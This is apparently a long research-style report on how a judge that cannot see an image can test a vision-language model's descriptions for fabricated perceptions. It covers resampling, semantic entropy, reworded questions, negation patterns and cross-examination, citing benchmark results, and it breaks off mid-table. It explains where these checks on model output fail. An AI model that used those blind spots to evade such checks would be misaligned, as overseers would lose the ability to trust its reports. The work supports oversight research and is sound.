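# Consistency and cross-examination as checks on what a model says it perceives, when the judge cannot perceive the input

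## What a judge who cannot see the image has to decide

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant design, in which a visual encoder that turns the image into numbers is joined to a large language model that writes the answer. Because the language model has trained on a great deal of text about streets, kitchens and chest X-rays, it can write a plausible description with little or no information from the encoder. Anyone who can see the image can catch this by comparing it with the description, but the judges in this report cannot see it.

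A "blind judge" is any person or model that rules on claims about an input it cannot perceive. Blind and low-vision people are in that position whenever an app describes a medicine bottle to them, and *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of 3D modelling by blind and low-vision makers, notes that they cannot independently confirm what the app tells them. Researchers also create this situation deliberately. To study whether a weaker model can supervise stronger ones, Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, let two vision-language models that disagree about an image argue before a text-only model. The text-only model receives their descriptions and the transcript, but not the image. The same difficulty arises with sound recordings and sensor readings, though most of the evidence concerns images.

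A model that cannot see an image can do better by questioning one that can. Huang and colleagues built a system in which DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, questions a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for up to five turns. On MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with pictures, DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.1% from the text of the problems alone and 72.7% with the small model's help, while the small model by itself scored 65.1%. These scores are averages, however, and a judge usually has to make a single decision based on one description.

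Suppose a text-only judge receives a model's description of a street photograph. According to the description, the sky is blue and a parked car has the licence plate KVD 4817. Both are perceptual claims, meaning statements about what the input contains. A claim is grounded if the model makes it because of what is in the photograph, so that a different plate would have led to a different claim. The judge has to decide whether the two claims are grounded.

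### Three ways for the description to fail

The model may have used the photograph but misread it, for example by reading a B on the plate as an 8 or describing the navy car as black. *HalluScope* (2026) lists misread text or numbers, and wrong colours for correctly identified objects, among failures of perception. In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), a study of how blind people check tools that describe images, a blind interviewee reported that the app Seeing AI read "10/01" on a work document as October 1st, when the date was January 10th.

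In a second kind of failure, the model reads the photograph but adds a detail that is not there. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that reports "a man surfing" in a picture of only beach and sea. Another interviewee in *Misfitting With AI* tried Be My AI, a description app, in a familiar bar and heard it list brands that the bar did not sell. The interviewee guessed that the app had found one tequila, assumed there was another next to it, and made up the label.

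A model may also describe a photograph without using it at all. The upload may have failed and the model may have written a description anyway, an error that Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call a mirage. One model they tested reported the Texas license plate "BYR 3342" with no photograph attached. An image can also arrive without affecting the answer. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HALLUSIONBENCH*, gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of that year, a map on which they had swapped Delaware and Arizona. When asked which state lay farthest north, it gave the same answer as it had without a map. The answer came from the model's text prior, meaning what the model expects from the question and its training alone. A fabricated perception is a perceptual claim that a model presents as observed but produces without using the input, whether the claim is about one surfer in a real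 seascape or an entire street.

Sorting errors into these kinds is hard even for people who have the image. Guan and colleagues use two classes: "visual illusion" for misread images and "language hallucination" for perceptions formed without relevant visual input. The second class covers both added details and whole inventions, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) restates it as strong priors overriding the visual evidence. To tell the classes apart, Guan and colleagues compared answers across original, edited and missing images. Even with the images and the correct answers, neither of which a blind judge has, human evaluators left about 32% of GPT-4V's failures as mixed or uncertain. They attributed 46% to visual illusion and 22% to language hallucination.

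Omission is also a problem for users. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, mention a medicine description that leaves out the warning label. Every claim in such a description may be supported by the image, and checking those claims will not reveal what is missing.

### What the judge can do

Not every judge has all of these powers, but the checks open to one who cannot perceive the input are roughly these:

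- The judge can read a single transcript and look for contradictions, implausible details or hedged wording.
- By resampling, the judge puts the same question to the same model several times, with randomness in its output, and compares the answers.
- Rewording changes the question while keeping its meaning, to find out whether the answer moves with the phrasing.
- In cross-examination, the judge asks follow-up questions chosen to bring out contradictions in the account already given.
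- The judge can consult other models and compare their descriptions of the same file.
- In a debate, two models argue for different answers before the judge; in a consultancy, one model argues for its answer and the judge may question it.
- A judge who controls the file can withhold it or swap it for another, without perceiving either, and watch whether the description changes.

The first check, judging a single description on its own, takes the least effort and is probably the weakest. Chen and colleagues asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of nine images. Given one description, participants flagged 0.53 claims per image on average. In 13 of the 24 cases their reason was a lack of detail, which is a poor guide to fabrication because an invented description can also be detailed. One participant judged a chart description very reliable because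 it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", but that chart was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors. When participants instead got a digest of nine descriptions (three from each of three models), with agreements and disagreements marked, they flagged 2.62 claims per image. Some of that increase must be because nine descriptions contain more wrong claims than one. Still, 91 of the 118 flags with the digest were on claims the researchers classed as incorrect or speculative, compared with 18 of 24 with the single description, so the extra flags were not mainly noise.

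Blind people can also check a description in ways that a text-only judge cannot, such as shaking a can or asking a passer-by. One interviewee in *Misfitting With AI* had Be My AI read out the extension number of an office phone, then dialled it and reached the school counsellor. The judge in the street example has only the models' output to work from.

### How much an agreement is worth

Say the judge asks for the description twice and both versions contain the plate KVD 4817. How much this counts for depends on how often it would happen if the model had used the photograph and how often if it had not. The quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio:

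P(agreement | grounded) / P(agreement | fabricated)

After the second answer, the judge uses Bayes' rule to multiply the earlier odds that the claim is grounded by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the match doesn't change the odds, however impressive it looks.

The bottom half of the ratio comes from guess rates. The guess rate of an answer is the probability that a model without the input would give it. If a model invents a plate twice, independently, the probability that both inventions are some particular plate is that plate's guess rate multiplied by itself. Adding up over all possible plates gives the probability that the two inventions match:

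P(agreement | fabricated) = g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + …

where g₁, g₂ and so on are the guess rates of the possible answers. "Independently" carries weight here. The essay *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* spells out the condition for witnesses: once the truth of the matter is fixed, one witness's assertion does not change the probability of the other's. For two fabrications the corresponding condition is that, given the guess rates, the first invention does not make the second more likely to match it. A model that can read its own earlier answer plainly violates this.

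The numbers in this example are invented. Grounded descriptions agree 90% of the time on either claim, and slips account for the rest. When the model guesses the sky's colour, it guesses blue 89% of the time, grey 9% and white 2%, so two independent guesses agree about 80% of the time (the sum of the squares). When it guesses the plate, it draws evenly from a thousand strings, so two guesses agree 0.1% of the time. The judge starts from even odds.

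| Claim | Agreement if grounded | Agreement if fabricated | Ratio | Chance of grounding after a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence plate | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 99.9% | 9% |
| Colour of the sky | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |

The match on the plate is almost conclusive evidence that the model used the photograph for the plate. The match on the sky is very weak evidence, because a model with no photograph would usually give the same answer. A mismatch on the sky would be more informative. Asking about the sky repeatedly doesn't help much either. If a grounded answer gives the right colour 95% of the time, ten matches out of ten produce a likelihood ratio just under 2, which raises even odds to a probability of about two in three. The judge does better to ask about something hard to guess.

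The result depends heavily on the 0.1% chance that two invented plates match. A thousand strings is a tiny share of the plates that exist, so the figure already allows for a model with narrow habits, but not for one with a strong favourite. If the model produces KVD 4817 half the time when it has no photograph, two inventions match at least 25% of the time, the ratio drops to 3.6 or less, and the 99.9% drops to 78% or less. A judge cannot tell from the question alone how often guesses will match. A long string of characters looks hard to guess, but the match rate depends on how this particular model guesses, which has to be measured.

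The ratios in the table also average over every answer on which two descriptions might agree. A judge who knows which answer came back can use a more exact ratio. Suppose both descriptions have a green sky, that a model without the photograph would write "green" once in a thousand times, and that one street photograph in ten thousand has a green sky. Two invented descriptions would then agree on green once in a million times, and two grounded descriptions about ninety times in a million. The ratio is 90, whereas agreement on sky color was almost no evidence when the answer was blue. Philosophers of testimony call this "too odd not to be true" reasoning. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in *Bayesian Epistemology* by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, examines how a less plausible report from several independent witnesses may earn more confidence than a more plausible one.

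The judge should not doubt a report of the plate just because the odds against any given plate are enormous. In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, McGrew (2025) explains that an outcome that is improbable only because it is specific, like the winning number in a fair lottery, does not lower the credibility of the witness who reports it. A green sky is improbable for reasons beyond being specific, so a report of one does invite doubt at first, though McGrew argues that agreement between independent witnesses can restore the lost credibility.

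The starting odds also matter. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* sets out the philosopher C. I. Lewis's 1946 argument that agreement alone cannot make reports probable, and that each report needs some credibility of its own. In the street example, if the judge knows that the file never reached the model, the odds of grounding are zero, and multiplying them by 900 still gives zero. If the judge thinks only one description in a hundred is grounded, the match on the plate raises the chance to about 90%, which may or may not be enough to act on.

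If the plate in the description came from the photograph, that is good evidence that the file arrived and that the model made some use of it, so the model is less likely to have invented the whole street. It is much weaker evidence that the model invented no details. The same description can include a cyclist who is not in the photograph, so the judge has to test the cyclist separately.

Even for the plate, the 99.9% is confidence that the model used the photograph, not that the plate is KVD 4817. If mud makes a 3 look like an 8, a model that looks carefully will report the 8 every time. If the model misreads one plate in ten, always in the same way, the chance that the number is right stays near 90% after two matching answers or two hundred. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) makes the point about a more demanding test, which measures whether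 a model's verdict follows a change to the image: a model that always gave the opposite of the correct verdict would get a perfect score. Asadi and colleagues observe that an answer produced without any image can also be correct. An invented blue sky, for example, will be right on most sunny days. Evidence of grounding is enough for a judge who only needs to know whether the upload worked, but a judge who wants to trace the car's owner also needs evidence that the number is right.

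## The case for asking again: resampled descriptions and reworded questions

Resampling needs only one model and a text box, so almost any blind judge can do it. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, drawing one, and repeating. If it has read the plate in the street photograph, almost all the probability goes to K, then to V, then to D, and repeated draws produce the same plate. If nothing in the photograph supports a plate, the probability spreads over many letters and digits, and the plate changes from one draw to the next. Unlike a human liar, who can remember the first version and repeat it, a model asked in a fresh session has no record of what it wrote before, so an invented detail should vary between answers while a perceived one recurs.

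Researchers first used this idea to check what text-only models know. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compare two prompts. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model puts a high probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it has too little information to favour one word, so it spreads the probability over many. To test whether this difference shows up in repeated answers, they had GPT-3, then the state of the art, write 238 encyclopaedia-style passages on subjects from Wikipedia biographies, and drew 20 further passages from the same prompt for each. Annotators judged 40% of the 1,908 sentences in the original passages entirely wrong and another 33% partly wrong. Scores based on agreement with the extra passages identified the false sentences better than scores based on the probabilities GPT-3 had given its own words. Agreement can also be measured when companies hide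 those probabilities from users, as they often do.

Semantic entropy, the other standard tool, was also first used on text. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* applied it to hallucinations. It measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, so a low value means that the samples agree.

### From ten answers to a score

Whichever score the judge prefers, the steps are much the same:

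1. Sample. The judge sends the same request in separate sessions, with the temperature (the setting that controls how random the draws are) above zero. At zero the model writes nearly the same text every time, and agreement means nothing. Manakul and colleagues used 1.0 for their extra passages.
2. Split the description into claims. "A navy car with the plate KVD 4817 stands under a blue sky" contains a colour, a plate and the weather, and one score for the whole sentence can hide a bad claim among good ones.
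3. Group the answers by meaning. A language model can do this by checking whether each of two answers follows from the other. "A navy car" and "a dark blue car" go together. "A car" stays apart, because "a navy car" does not follow from it.
4. Score each claim by how the answers fall into groups.

Free descriptions cause trouble at the last two steps because they leave things out. In one version of SelfCheckGPT, a language model checks whether each extra passage supports a sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. If the sentence is about the plate, a description that never mentions the plate would probably get a no, even though it doesn't contradict the sentence. Another version weighs only support against contradiction. The judge can avoid the problem by asking about the plate directly ten times.

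Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, carry semantic entropy over to images and write it as:

U = −[p(c₁) log p(c₁) + p(c₂) log p(c₂) + …]

Each c is a group of answers with the same meaning, and p(c) is the probability of that group. A judge who has only text can estimate p(c) as the share of answers in c.

Suppose the judge asks for the plate ten times and gets KVD 4817 seven times, KVD 4811 twice and "too blurred to read" once. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1), which comes to 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Ten identical answers would score 0, and ten different answers would score the maximum, log 10, or 2.30.

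Suppose the model has no photograph and guesses the colour of the sky, choosing blue 89% of the time as in the earlier example. Ten guesses would typically give nine blues and one grey, with an entropy of 0.33. The invented sky would look more reliable than the plate the model had read. The judge therefore learns little from an entropy without knowing how much blind guesses at the same question would vary. The likelihood ratio depends on guess rates in the same way.

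### What rewording adds

A model can also get stuck on a wrong answer to a particular phrasing. Zhang and colleagues show a case in which a false answer stayed almost the same across samples even at a higher temperature. They also found that models usually call their own false answers certain, so asking a model how confident it is does not help much either. But if the answer comes from the wording of the question and not from the image, rewording the question should change it.

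VL-Uncertainty combines rewording with slight changes to the image. The vision-language model first answers the original question at a low temperature. A small language model then rewords the question five times, a program makes five blurred copies of the image, and the vision-language model answers each pair. The method flags the first answer if the entropy of the five new answers, grouped by meaning, exceeds 1. With natural logarithms, that happens whenever no three of the five share a meaning.

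On MM-Vet, a set of 218 open questions about images, this procedure correctly classified 64% to 82% of answers as true or false, depending on the model. Semantic entropy from plain resampling classified 55% to 79% correctly and did worse on each of the ten models. Most of the gain seems to depend on blurring the images. Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Plain resampling classified 158 of the 218 answers correctly, rewording alone 162, blurring alone 168, and rewording and blurring together 179. A judge who cannot alter the image file can only reword the questions, and the gain of four answers from rewording alone is too small to rely on.

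The method's accuracy also depends on which model rewords the questions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the rewriting model with a smaller one, accuracy fell from 82% to 51%, because the smaller model could not preserve the meaning of complex questions. With a larger model, accuracy fell to 73%, apparently because that model added details. They compared these settings on the same 218 questions they used to report the result, so part of the advantage may not carry over to new questions.

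Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, rely only on questions. They take an answer from a vision-language model and have a second model write up to five questions that the answer would fit. They ask the first model these questions and count how often its answer stays the same. With BLIP, a small model by current standards, more consistent answers were more often correct on all three question sets they tried. The link was weakest on AdVQA, a set that people wrote to fool such models.

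How much this helps depends on whether the judge has the model's confidence scores. On OK-VQA, where the questions require outside knowledge, BLIP can answer 25% of all questions while keeping errors to 20% if it declines the ones on which it is least confident. Among the questions where all five rewordings brought the same answer, it can answer 44% at that error rate. But a judge who has no confidence scores and trusts every fully consistent answer would do badly. Khan and Fu's figures imply that between 40% and 45% of those answers were wrong, compared with more than 45% of all answers. On AdVQA, between 50% and 55% of the fully consistent answers were wrong, compared with just over 56% overall.

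A text-only judge could not copy the procedure exactly, because the model that writes the new questions looks at the image. That model doesn't see the original question, so some of its rewordings differ in meaning from the original. For the answer "water" it produced "where is the surfboard?" and "what is the man surfing on?" Khan and Fu were surprised that consistency still helped. A question written to fit an answer may also steer the model being tested back to that answer, which would make false answers look more stable than they are.

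### A pattern of fourteen numbers

Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *UHP Detection*, argue that a single score discards too much. UHP stands for "Unique Hallucination Pattern". Their method starts from a yes/no question such as "Is there a cat in the image?" and the model's answer to it. A language model turns the question into a statement ("There is a cat in the image") and its negation ("There is no cat in the image"). The vision-language model then judges each statement true or false under two kinds of change, which gives four groups of verdicts:

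| | Statement | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten altered copies of the image, same words | group 1 | group 2 |
| Four paraphrases, same image | group 3 | group 4 |

Each of the four groups yields two numbers, the share of verdicts that fit the original answer and the share of pairs of verdicts that match each other. A verdict of "false" fits an original answer of "yes" if the statement is a negation. The differences between the groups on the first measure add six more numbers, for a total of fourteen. A simple classifier, trained on questions with known answers, then uses these numbers to predict whether the original answer was wrong.

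Negating the statement can expose a model that answers "true" to nearly everything, which paraphrasing alone cannot do. Suppose the model has answered yes to the original question, then labels all four versions of "There is a cat" true and all four versions of "There is no cat" true. The verdicts within each group match perfectly, so a judge who had only reworded the first statement would see complete consistency. But agreement with the original answer is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second.

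Ezzati and colleagues drew 2,000 questions from each of two visual hallucination benchmarks, AMBER and PhD, and held out a fifth of them for testing. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table compares their method with the best earlier "black-box" score for each model. A black-box score uses only the model's answers.

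| Benchmark | Model | Best earlier black-box score | UHP, paraphrases only | UHP, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | InstructBLIP-7B | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| AMBER | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AMBER | InternVL-4B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| PhD | InstructBLIP-7B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| PhD | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| PhD | InternVL-4B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

On AMBER the improvement is large. The five earlier scores, which include several versions of SelfCheckGPT and VL-Uncertainty, range from 0.51 to 0.76, while the full pattern reaches 0.78 to 0.84. PhD is harder for every method. With InstructBLIP on PhD, one of the earlier black-box scores does slightly better than UHP, and so do five "white-box" scores, which use the model's internal probabilities.

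For a judge who cannot alter the file, the relevant column is the one for paraphrases only, which still uses the negations but leaves the image unchanged. On AMBER, such a judge would lose between 0.02 and 0.10 of AUROC and still beat the earlier scores. On PhD, the judge would do worse than the best earlier score with two of the three models.

Running the full method takes 30 calls to the vision-language model for each question. A version with ten calls reaches 0.73 to 0.82 on AMBER, which is still ahead of the earlier scores. (In Ezzati and colleagues' own comparison at equal cost, the figures for the earlier methods match their results on PhD and not on AMBER, which makes the gap look too wide for Qwen2.5-VL and too narrow for InternVL-4B.)

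The larger obstacle for a blind judge is training the classifier, because somebody who can see the images or already has the correct answers must label examples for each model. The judge could use labels from a public benchmark, but the classifier then performs worse. With Qwen2.5-VL, a classifier trained on AMBER and tested on PhD scores 0.68, compared with 0.79 for one trained on PhD. The evidence also covers only yes/no questions and three small open models. A free description would first have to be turned into a list of yes/no questions, which Ezzati and colleagues leave to future work because reliable labels are lacking.

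### Answers that are steady and false

The obvious objection to asking again is that some false answers hardly vary, as Ezzati and colleagues acknowledge. With InstructBLIP on AMBER, they found false answers that stayed the same across every paraphrase and correct answers that changed. They propose looking at agreement on a statement together with agreement on its negation, since false answers tended to combine high agreement on the statement with low agreement on the negation.

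That remedy works only when the model contradicts itself. A model that reports a blue sky because skies are usually blue can call every version of "The sky is blue" true and every version of "The sky is not blue" false, both on the original photograph and on ten slightly altered copies. All four groups then agree perfectly with the original answer, and the differences are all zero. A model that based its answer on the photograph would produce the same fourteen numbers, so no classifier could use them to tell the two models apart.

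This problem is worse for images than for text. A model writing about Lionel Messi should draw on its training, so a consistent answer is some evidence that the training covered him. But a description of a photograph should come from the photograph, and the judge is trying to catch answers that are consistent only because of training. Manakul and colleagues' argument assumes that false statements come from flat probabilities, which is plausible for an unknown person called John Smith but much less plausible for the colour of the sky or the presence of a fridge in a kitchen.

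The judge needs to know whether a claim is grounded or fabricated, but the published accuracy figures measure something slightly different. VL-Uncertainty and UHP detection both count any wrong answer as a hallucination. A steady misreading of a muddy plate therefore counts against the method although it is grounded, and a steady lucky guess about the sky counts in its favour. These experiments do not measure the AUROC for telling grounded claims from fabricated ones, which could be higher or lower than the figures in the table.

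### Poor photographs, ambiguous questions and long answers

The studies so far mostly used older or smaller models. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on photographs that blind people had taken and asked questions about. Earlier annotators had labeled why people's answers to these questions differed, and Wang and colleagues used those labels to select 150 clean items, 150 with poor images, 150 with vague or subjective questions, and 122 in which the image does not settle the question, usually because the question could refer to several things. They then sampled ten answers to each item and checked whether semantic entropy and similar scores were higher for the uncertain items than for the clean ones.

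Across the nine models, the AUROC for semantic entropy ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 for bad questions, from 0.67 to 0.87 for bad images, and from 0.66 to 0.81 for questions that the image does not settle. The last type had the lowest score of the three on eight of the nine models. This weakness matters for a blind judge. If two cars stand in the street and the judge asks about "the car", the model may describe the same one every time, and ten matching answers would give no sign of the second car. Ambiguity can still raise these scores, however. Wang and colleagues edited questions about computer-generated scenes, where they could be certain that several objects fitted the edited question. In the two models they tried, semantic entropy and similar scores rose much more often after these edits than after harmless ones.

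VL-Uncertainty did not repeat its earlier success. Its mix of blurring and rewording scored below semantic entropy from plain resampling with the same sampler on most models and sources of uncertainty. On Gemini 3.8 Flash with poor images, it scored 0.51, against 0.59 for plain resampling. Although Zhang and colleagues looked for wrong answers and Wang and colleagues for uncertain inputs, the result is a reason not to assume that rewording improves on asking the same question again.

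Wang and colleagues also damaged images and questions on purpose and looked for answers that went from right to wrong. The change in a score distinguished these answers from those that stayed right with a median AUROC of only 0.60. The score on the damaged input alone did better, at 0.69. At that level, the right answer still looks more suspect than the wrong one in about three of every ten random pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

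Wang and colleagues' most useful finding for a judge may be that, on two models, answer length separated poor images from clean ones better than semantic entropy did. The number of words in an answer had an AUROC of 0.87 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.78 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.77 and 0.67 for semantic entropy. This is largely because models refuse to answer when a photograph is bad. Gemma 4 12B refused 71% of the questions about poor images and 3% of those about clean ones, and its refusals differ in length from its ordinary answers. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the AUROC of the best sampling score fell to 0.67 on Gemma 4 12B and to 0.51, about chance, on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second figure depends on how they apply the control, and other versions give 0.66 and 0.73. Several models kept AUROCs of about 0.8 on poor images after the control, so sampling scores do carry information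 beyond length, but the amount varies widely between models.

Part of the apparent success of these entropy scores on poor images comes from refusals such as "I can't make this out", which already warn the user and that a judge can notice without a score. Refusals are also easier to catch than fabricated perceptions, which by definition are presented as observed.

The wording of the judge's request affects how often this warning appears. A judge might add "Answer with a short phrase" because short answers are easier to group by meaning, but models may then be less likely to admit that they can't answer. When Wang and colleagues added this instruction for four models, refusal rates on poor images fell from 27–71% to 11–43%.

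### What the judge of the street photograph can take from this

Disagreement supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does. If one description gives the plate as KVD 4817 and another as RTF 2093, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the guess rates are. The judge should then not rely on the plate, and can conclude this without labelled examples or a trained classifier.

To assess whether the model invented the plate, the judge should read the answers as well as score them. Ten plates that differ from one another by a single character have the same semantic entropy as ten unrelated plates, 2.30, because the groups record only whether two answers mean the same thing. Near misses suggest that the model is trying to read a blurred plate, while unrelated plates suggest invention. A model could also produce near misses by slightly varying a plate it tends to invent, so they don't prove that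 it is reading, but they are a reason to ask for a better photograph before dismissing its account.

Agreement is weaker evidence on details that are easy to guess, such as the sky, and rewording the question doesn't help if the model's guess is the same under every wording. None of the image studies was designed to test what happens when the photograph never arrives, so they don't show how much invented plates vary when a model has nothing to look at.

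Resampling also checks each claim separately. The model may describe the same plate, driving side and shop-sign language every time, even if no single country has all three. The judge can discover this mismatch only by asking linked questions.

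## The case for follow-up questions: cross-examining one model

A false story is easier to repeat than to extend. Someone who has invented a lunch can describe it twice in the same words, but if asked who sat nearer the door, they have to make up an answer that fits the rest of the story. Cross-examination relies on this difficulty. Resampling mostly gives the judge more copies of the same claims, whereas each unanticipated question requires a new claim, which could contradict an earlier one.

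### What liars fail to prepare

Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested the idea on people in *Outsmarting the Liars*. They interviewed pairs who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs were lying, and all of them had time to prepare. The interviewer saw each person alone and began with questions a liar would expect, such as what the two had done in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked unexpected questions about space and time, such as where they had sat in relation to the front door and how long the food had taken to arrive. Each person also drew the layout of the room. The liars' answers matched each other less well than the truth-tellers' answers, but only on the unexpected questions. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers by how well their answers to those questions matched, and the drawings worked particularly well.

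Without follow-up questions, consistency is a poor sign of honesty. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, reviewed the 20 studies of lying groups that they could find. Truth-tellers see little need to prepare and rely on memory, while liars agree on a simple story beforehand, so liars' statements are often as consistent as truth-tellers'. The same happens when one person is interviewed several times. Earlier studies had found no difference in consistency, which *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* says is probably because liars use a "repeat strategy" and try not to contradict what they said last time. Liars became less consistent when the second interview was a surprise and the interviewer asked focused questions and wanted quick answers.

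Unexpected questions can be ordinary. *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and choice reaction times* gives the example of a person who claims to have been born on 20 April and so should know that their zodiac sign is Aries. In a related experiment, reported in *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and mouse dynamics*, 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers answered questions about their identity. Each group made 2 errors in 240 answers to expected questions. On unexpected questions, the liars made 82 errors in 240 answers and the truth-tellers made 5.

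Other results are less encouraging. For *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) had 60 students move box files between two rooms on a campus and another 60 pretend to have done so. Ten interviewers judged who was lying immediately after questioning them, and unexpected questions did not raise their accuracy above chance. People who later read the transcripts were more accurate when the transcripts contained such questions. Parkhouse and Ormerod also cite a reanalysis of research on this and related techniques, in which statistical classification of the answers was right 78% of the time and human judgement 62%. The answers seem to contain evidence that people miss while listening. A judge who has a model's written answers can at least compare them line by line.

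Obscure questions are not always better, either. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, contradictions about peripheral details did not separate the guilty from the innocent better than contradictions about central ones, contrary to the study's prediction. Innocent people also slipped more often on peripheral details. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, liars who know about the technique may prepare spatial and other small details in advance.

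### Why each question needs its own session

In 2023, Cohen, Hamri, Geva and Globerson applied cross-examination to text-only models in *LM vs LM*. One language model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about a claim the examinee has made and looks for answers that conflict with the claim.

Comparing the accounts that people give in separate rooms is a method that also applies in this setting, but the psychologists' explanation for why unexpected questions expose liars does not. They argue that an unexpected question is mentally harder for a liar, who must invent an answer while keeping the story consistent, than for someone who can rely on memory. There is no reason to think that an unexpected question is any harder for a model than an expected one.

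A model that answers every question in one conversation receives its earlier answers along with each new question, so its answers are not independent, as those of witnesses in separate rooms would be. Suppose it has said that the shop sign in the street photograph is in Japanese. If the judge then asks which side of the road the cars use, the model can infer "the left" from its earlier answer without using the photograph. A more capable model will make such inferences better, so its false stories will be more consistent, like those of the liars who agreed on their story before the interview.

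The remedy is to ask each question in a new session, with the same file attached and nothing else from the earlier exchange. The two sessions are then like the two diners, except that both draw on the same model's expectations. They may therefore invent the same street, while two people who have never been to the restaurant may imagine different rooms.

### Closing the loop

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Closed Loop*, designed a cross-examination for images called LogicCheckGPT. The examiner is a text-only model, GPT-3.5, so a blind judge could run the same procedure. If the account mentions a cyclist, it goes like this:

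1. The examiner extracts the objects from the account, including the cyclist.
2. It asks the vision-language model to describe the cyclist in the image, up to three times, until it has at least five attributes.
3. It turns each attribute into a question that leaves out the object. If the cyclist is supposedly wearing red, the question asks for all the objects in the image that are wearing red.
4. It checks whether the cyclist appears in each answer. If so, that loop has closed.
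5. It divides the number of closed loops by the number of questions. If the result is below a threshold, it treats the cyclist as invented and removes it from the account.

Wu and colleagues reason that the attributes a model gives an invented object belong either to something else in the image or to nothing. In their example, a model describes a real banana as lying on the table and an invented apple as red. The model names the banana when the examiner asks what is on the table, but does not name the apple when asked what is red.

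The description in step 2 does not by itself help distinguish real objects from invented ones. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, gave an average of 5.4 attributes for both kinds, and for the other three models the averages differed by about half an attribute at most. A request to describe the cyclist implies that there is one, and the models answered as if there were. The question in step 3 does not imply that the object exists.

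Some loops close because of the model's general knowledge, not because it perceived the object. If one of the attributes is "has two wheels", the question leads back to a bicycle whether or not the photograph contains one. "Is to the left of the bakery door" is a much better test, because general knowledge does not connect it with bicycles.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are in an image. The table shows accuracy on its hardest version, with 300 questions. Half of these name objects that are absent but often occur alongside the ones present, so a model is more likely to say they are there. "Repeated sampling" is an adaptation of SelfCheckGPT.

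| Model | No check | Repeated sampling | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.7% | 66.7% | 82.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.7% | 73.0% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.3% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.7% | 87.7% | 89.0% |

For the two weaker models, follow-up questions clearly work better than asking the same question again. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since an overconfident model gives the same answer about an invented object in every sample. For the two stronger models, the advantage is four questions out of 300, which is too small to rely on. All four are early models, and the results do not show whether any advantage remains with current ones.

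The form of the questions mattered a good deal. A variant modelled on *LM vs LM*, which let GPT-3.5 ask whatever it liked for up to five rounds, did worse with most of the models. GPT-3.5 often drifted into questions about other things in the image when the object was real, and when the object was invented, it asked simple questions and the answers misled it. Accuracy also fell when an overall verdict on consistency from GPT-3.5 replaced the count of closed loops, so counting seems to work better than forming an impression, as with the human interviews.

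The judge still has to choose the threshold. Wu and colleagues set it at 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the model, so an object could pass even if most of its loops stayed open. A higher threshold removed many real objects. Models often leave things out when asked to list everything that is red, so one missing answer is weak evidence that the model invented the object. Somebody needs examples with known answers to find a good threshold.

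### A long caption against short answers

A judge can also look for a simpler contradiction, between a model's caption and its answer to a short question about the same image. In an example from *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025), LLaVA-1.5 wrote a caption that placed a potted plant on the floor of a living room. When it was given the same image without the caption and asked whether there was a potted plant, it answered no. Han, Hao and colleagues suggest that a long caption leaves more room for the model to rely on learned language patterns, while a short question focuses it on one thing in the image.

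To see how far the short answers could be trusted, they checked 100 questions by hand for each of two models. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

| Claim in the caption | "No" was correct | "Yes" was correct |
|---|---|---|
| An object is present | 94% | 97% |
| Two objects stand in some relation | 77% | 74% |
| An object has some attribute | 80% | 82% |

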